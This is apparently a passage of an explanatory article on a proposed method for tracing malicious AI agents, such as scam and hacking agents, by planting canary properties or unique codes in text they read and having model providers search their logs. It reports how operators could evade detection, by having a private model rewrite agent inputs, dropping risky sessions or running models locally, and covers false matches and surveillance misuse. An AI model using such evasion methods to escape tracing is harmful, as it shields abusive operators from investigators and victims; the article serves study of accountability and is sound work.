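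Using more canaries helps. With nine properties in a conversation, targeted rewriting reduced the share caught from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which a scammer would probably want to keep. However, the 100% probably came from a loose threshold, which produces more false matches. Requiring just four of the nine properties already lowered the share caught to 99.4%.

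Targeted rewriting also made the hacking agent less successful. It solved 46% of the challenges on unmarked pages. With six canaries, it solved 39% before rewriting and 17% after. With seven, it solved 31% before and 9% after. The canaries therefore lowered the success rate even without rewriting, which may make them easier for an operator to notice.

Another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that ran the agent, rewrote the agent's input. A stronger rewriter would probably do less damage. But if the operator used a hosted model, its provider would receive the original canaries, and an investigator could ask the provider for them. To avoid this, the operator has to run the rewriter privately.

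The strongest opponent also knew how many properties the investigator had picked and how many were needed for a match, and dropped every session that might match. With nine properties picked and six needed, it abandoned 84% of unmarked conversations. With slightly different settings, it abandoned 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. Those losses would ruin a scam that depends on reaching thousands of people, but an operator with one chosen victim could more easily walk away and try again later.

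The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the canaries look easier to detect than they are. The false-positive rate for hacking sessions was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions.

### How many innocent sessions match

Suppose a provider has 100,000 conversations active in the period and one belongs to the agent. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, about 1,500 other conversations would match by mistake. The stricter rule of six out of nine lowers the false-positive rate to 0.2%, but that still leaves about 200 false matches, and the rule misses the agent 21% of the time.

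Repeating the test would shorten the list. If the agent keeps talking through the same account, the investigator can pick a new combination and look for accounts that match both times. If the results were independent, the expected number of innocent matches would fall from 200 to 0.4, although the chance of catching the agent both times would fall to about 62%. Real results wouldn't be fully independent because, for example, a company that runs a complaints service has angry callers every day.

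A unique code avoids nearly all of these false matches. Trying one first makes sense because many operators, including MJ Rathbun's, may not be filtering what their agents read.

### When the logs lead nowhere

The largest gap is agents that run entirely on their operator's own computer, which leave nothing in a provider's logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method, arguing that capable agents usually depend on hosted models, even when the operators are criminals. For example, a suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. The argument is weaker for simple scams, which an open-weight model on a home computer could probably handle. In such cases an investigator may have to rely on style and behavioural fingerprints, which can point to a model but not to its operator.

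The method also assumes that each provider searches its logs honestly and doesn't warn the customer. An investigator who doesn't know which model the agent uses needs answers from all the likely providers, and one that refuses could be the one running the agent's model. Model attribution could suggest which provider to ask first, and a mistake would do less harm than if attribution were the only evidence.

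The account may not lead directly to the operator either. Someone could have opened it with false details, or it could belong to a go-between, as when Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. The investigator would then need the go-between's logs to find the customer.

Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs for a limited period, so a victim who realises months later that a friend was an AI agent may find that the provider has deleted the records. Searching for a unique code requires only the logged text, but some semantic searches must be done even sooner because they use the model's internal activity, which a provider would store only briefly.

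Keeping logs longer would make tracing easier, but it would mean storing more of everyone's private conversations. In the proposed system, the provider runs the search itself, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated sessions. Innocent customers whose conversations match may still face a review, and some could lose their accounts if the provider acts on the match alone.

Investigators could also misuse the system. A canary identifies the user of any agent that read the text, even if the agent did nothing wrong. On a public page, it would match every agent that visited in the period, unless the site gave each visitor a different code. A government could put canaries on a dissident website and ask providers which customers' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to limit and record requests, and to accept them only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason. These rules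 would protect readers only if someone independent of the government decided which reasons were legitimate.
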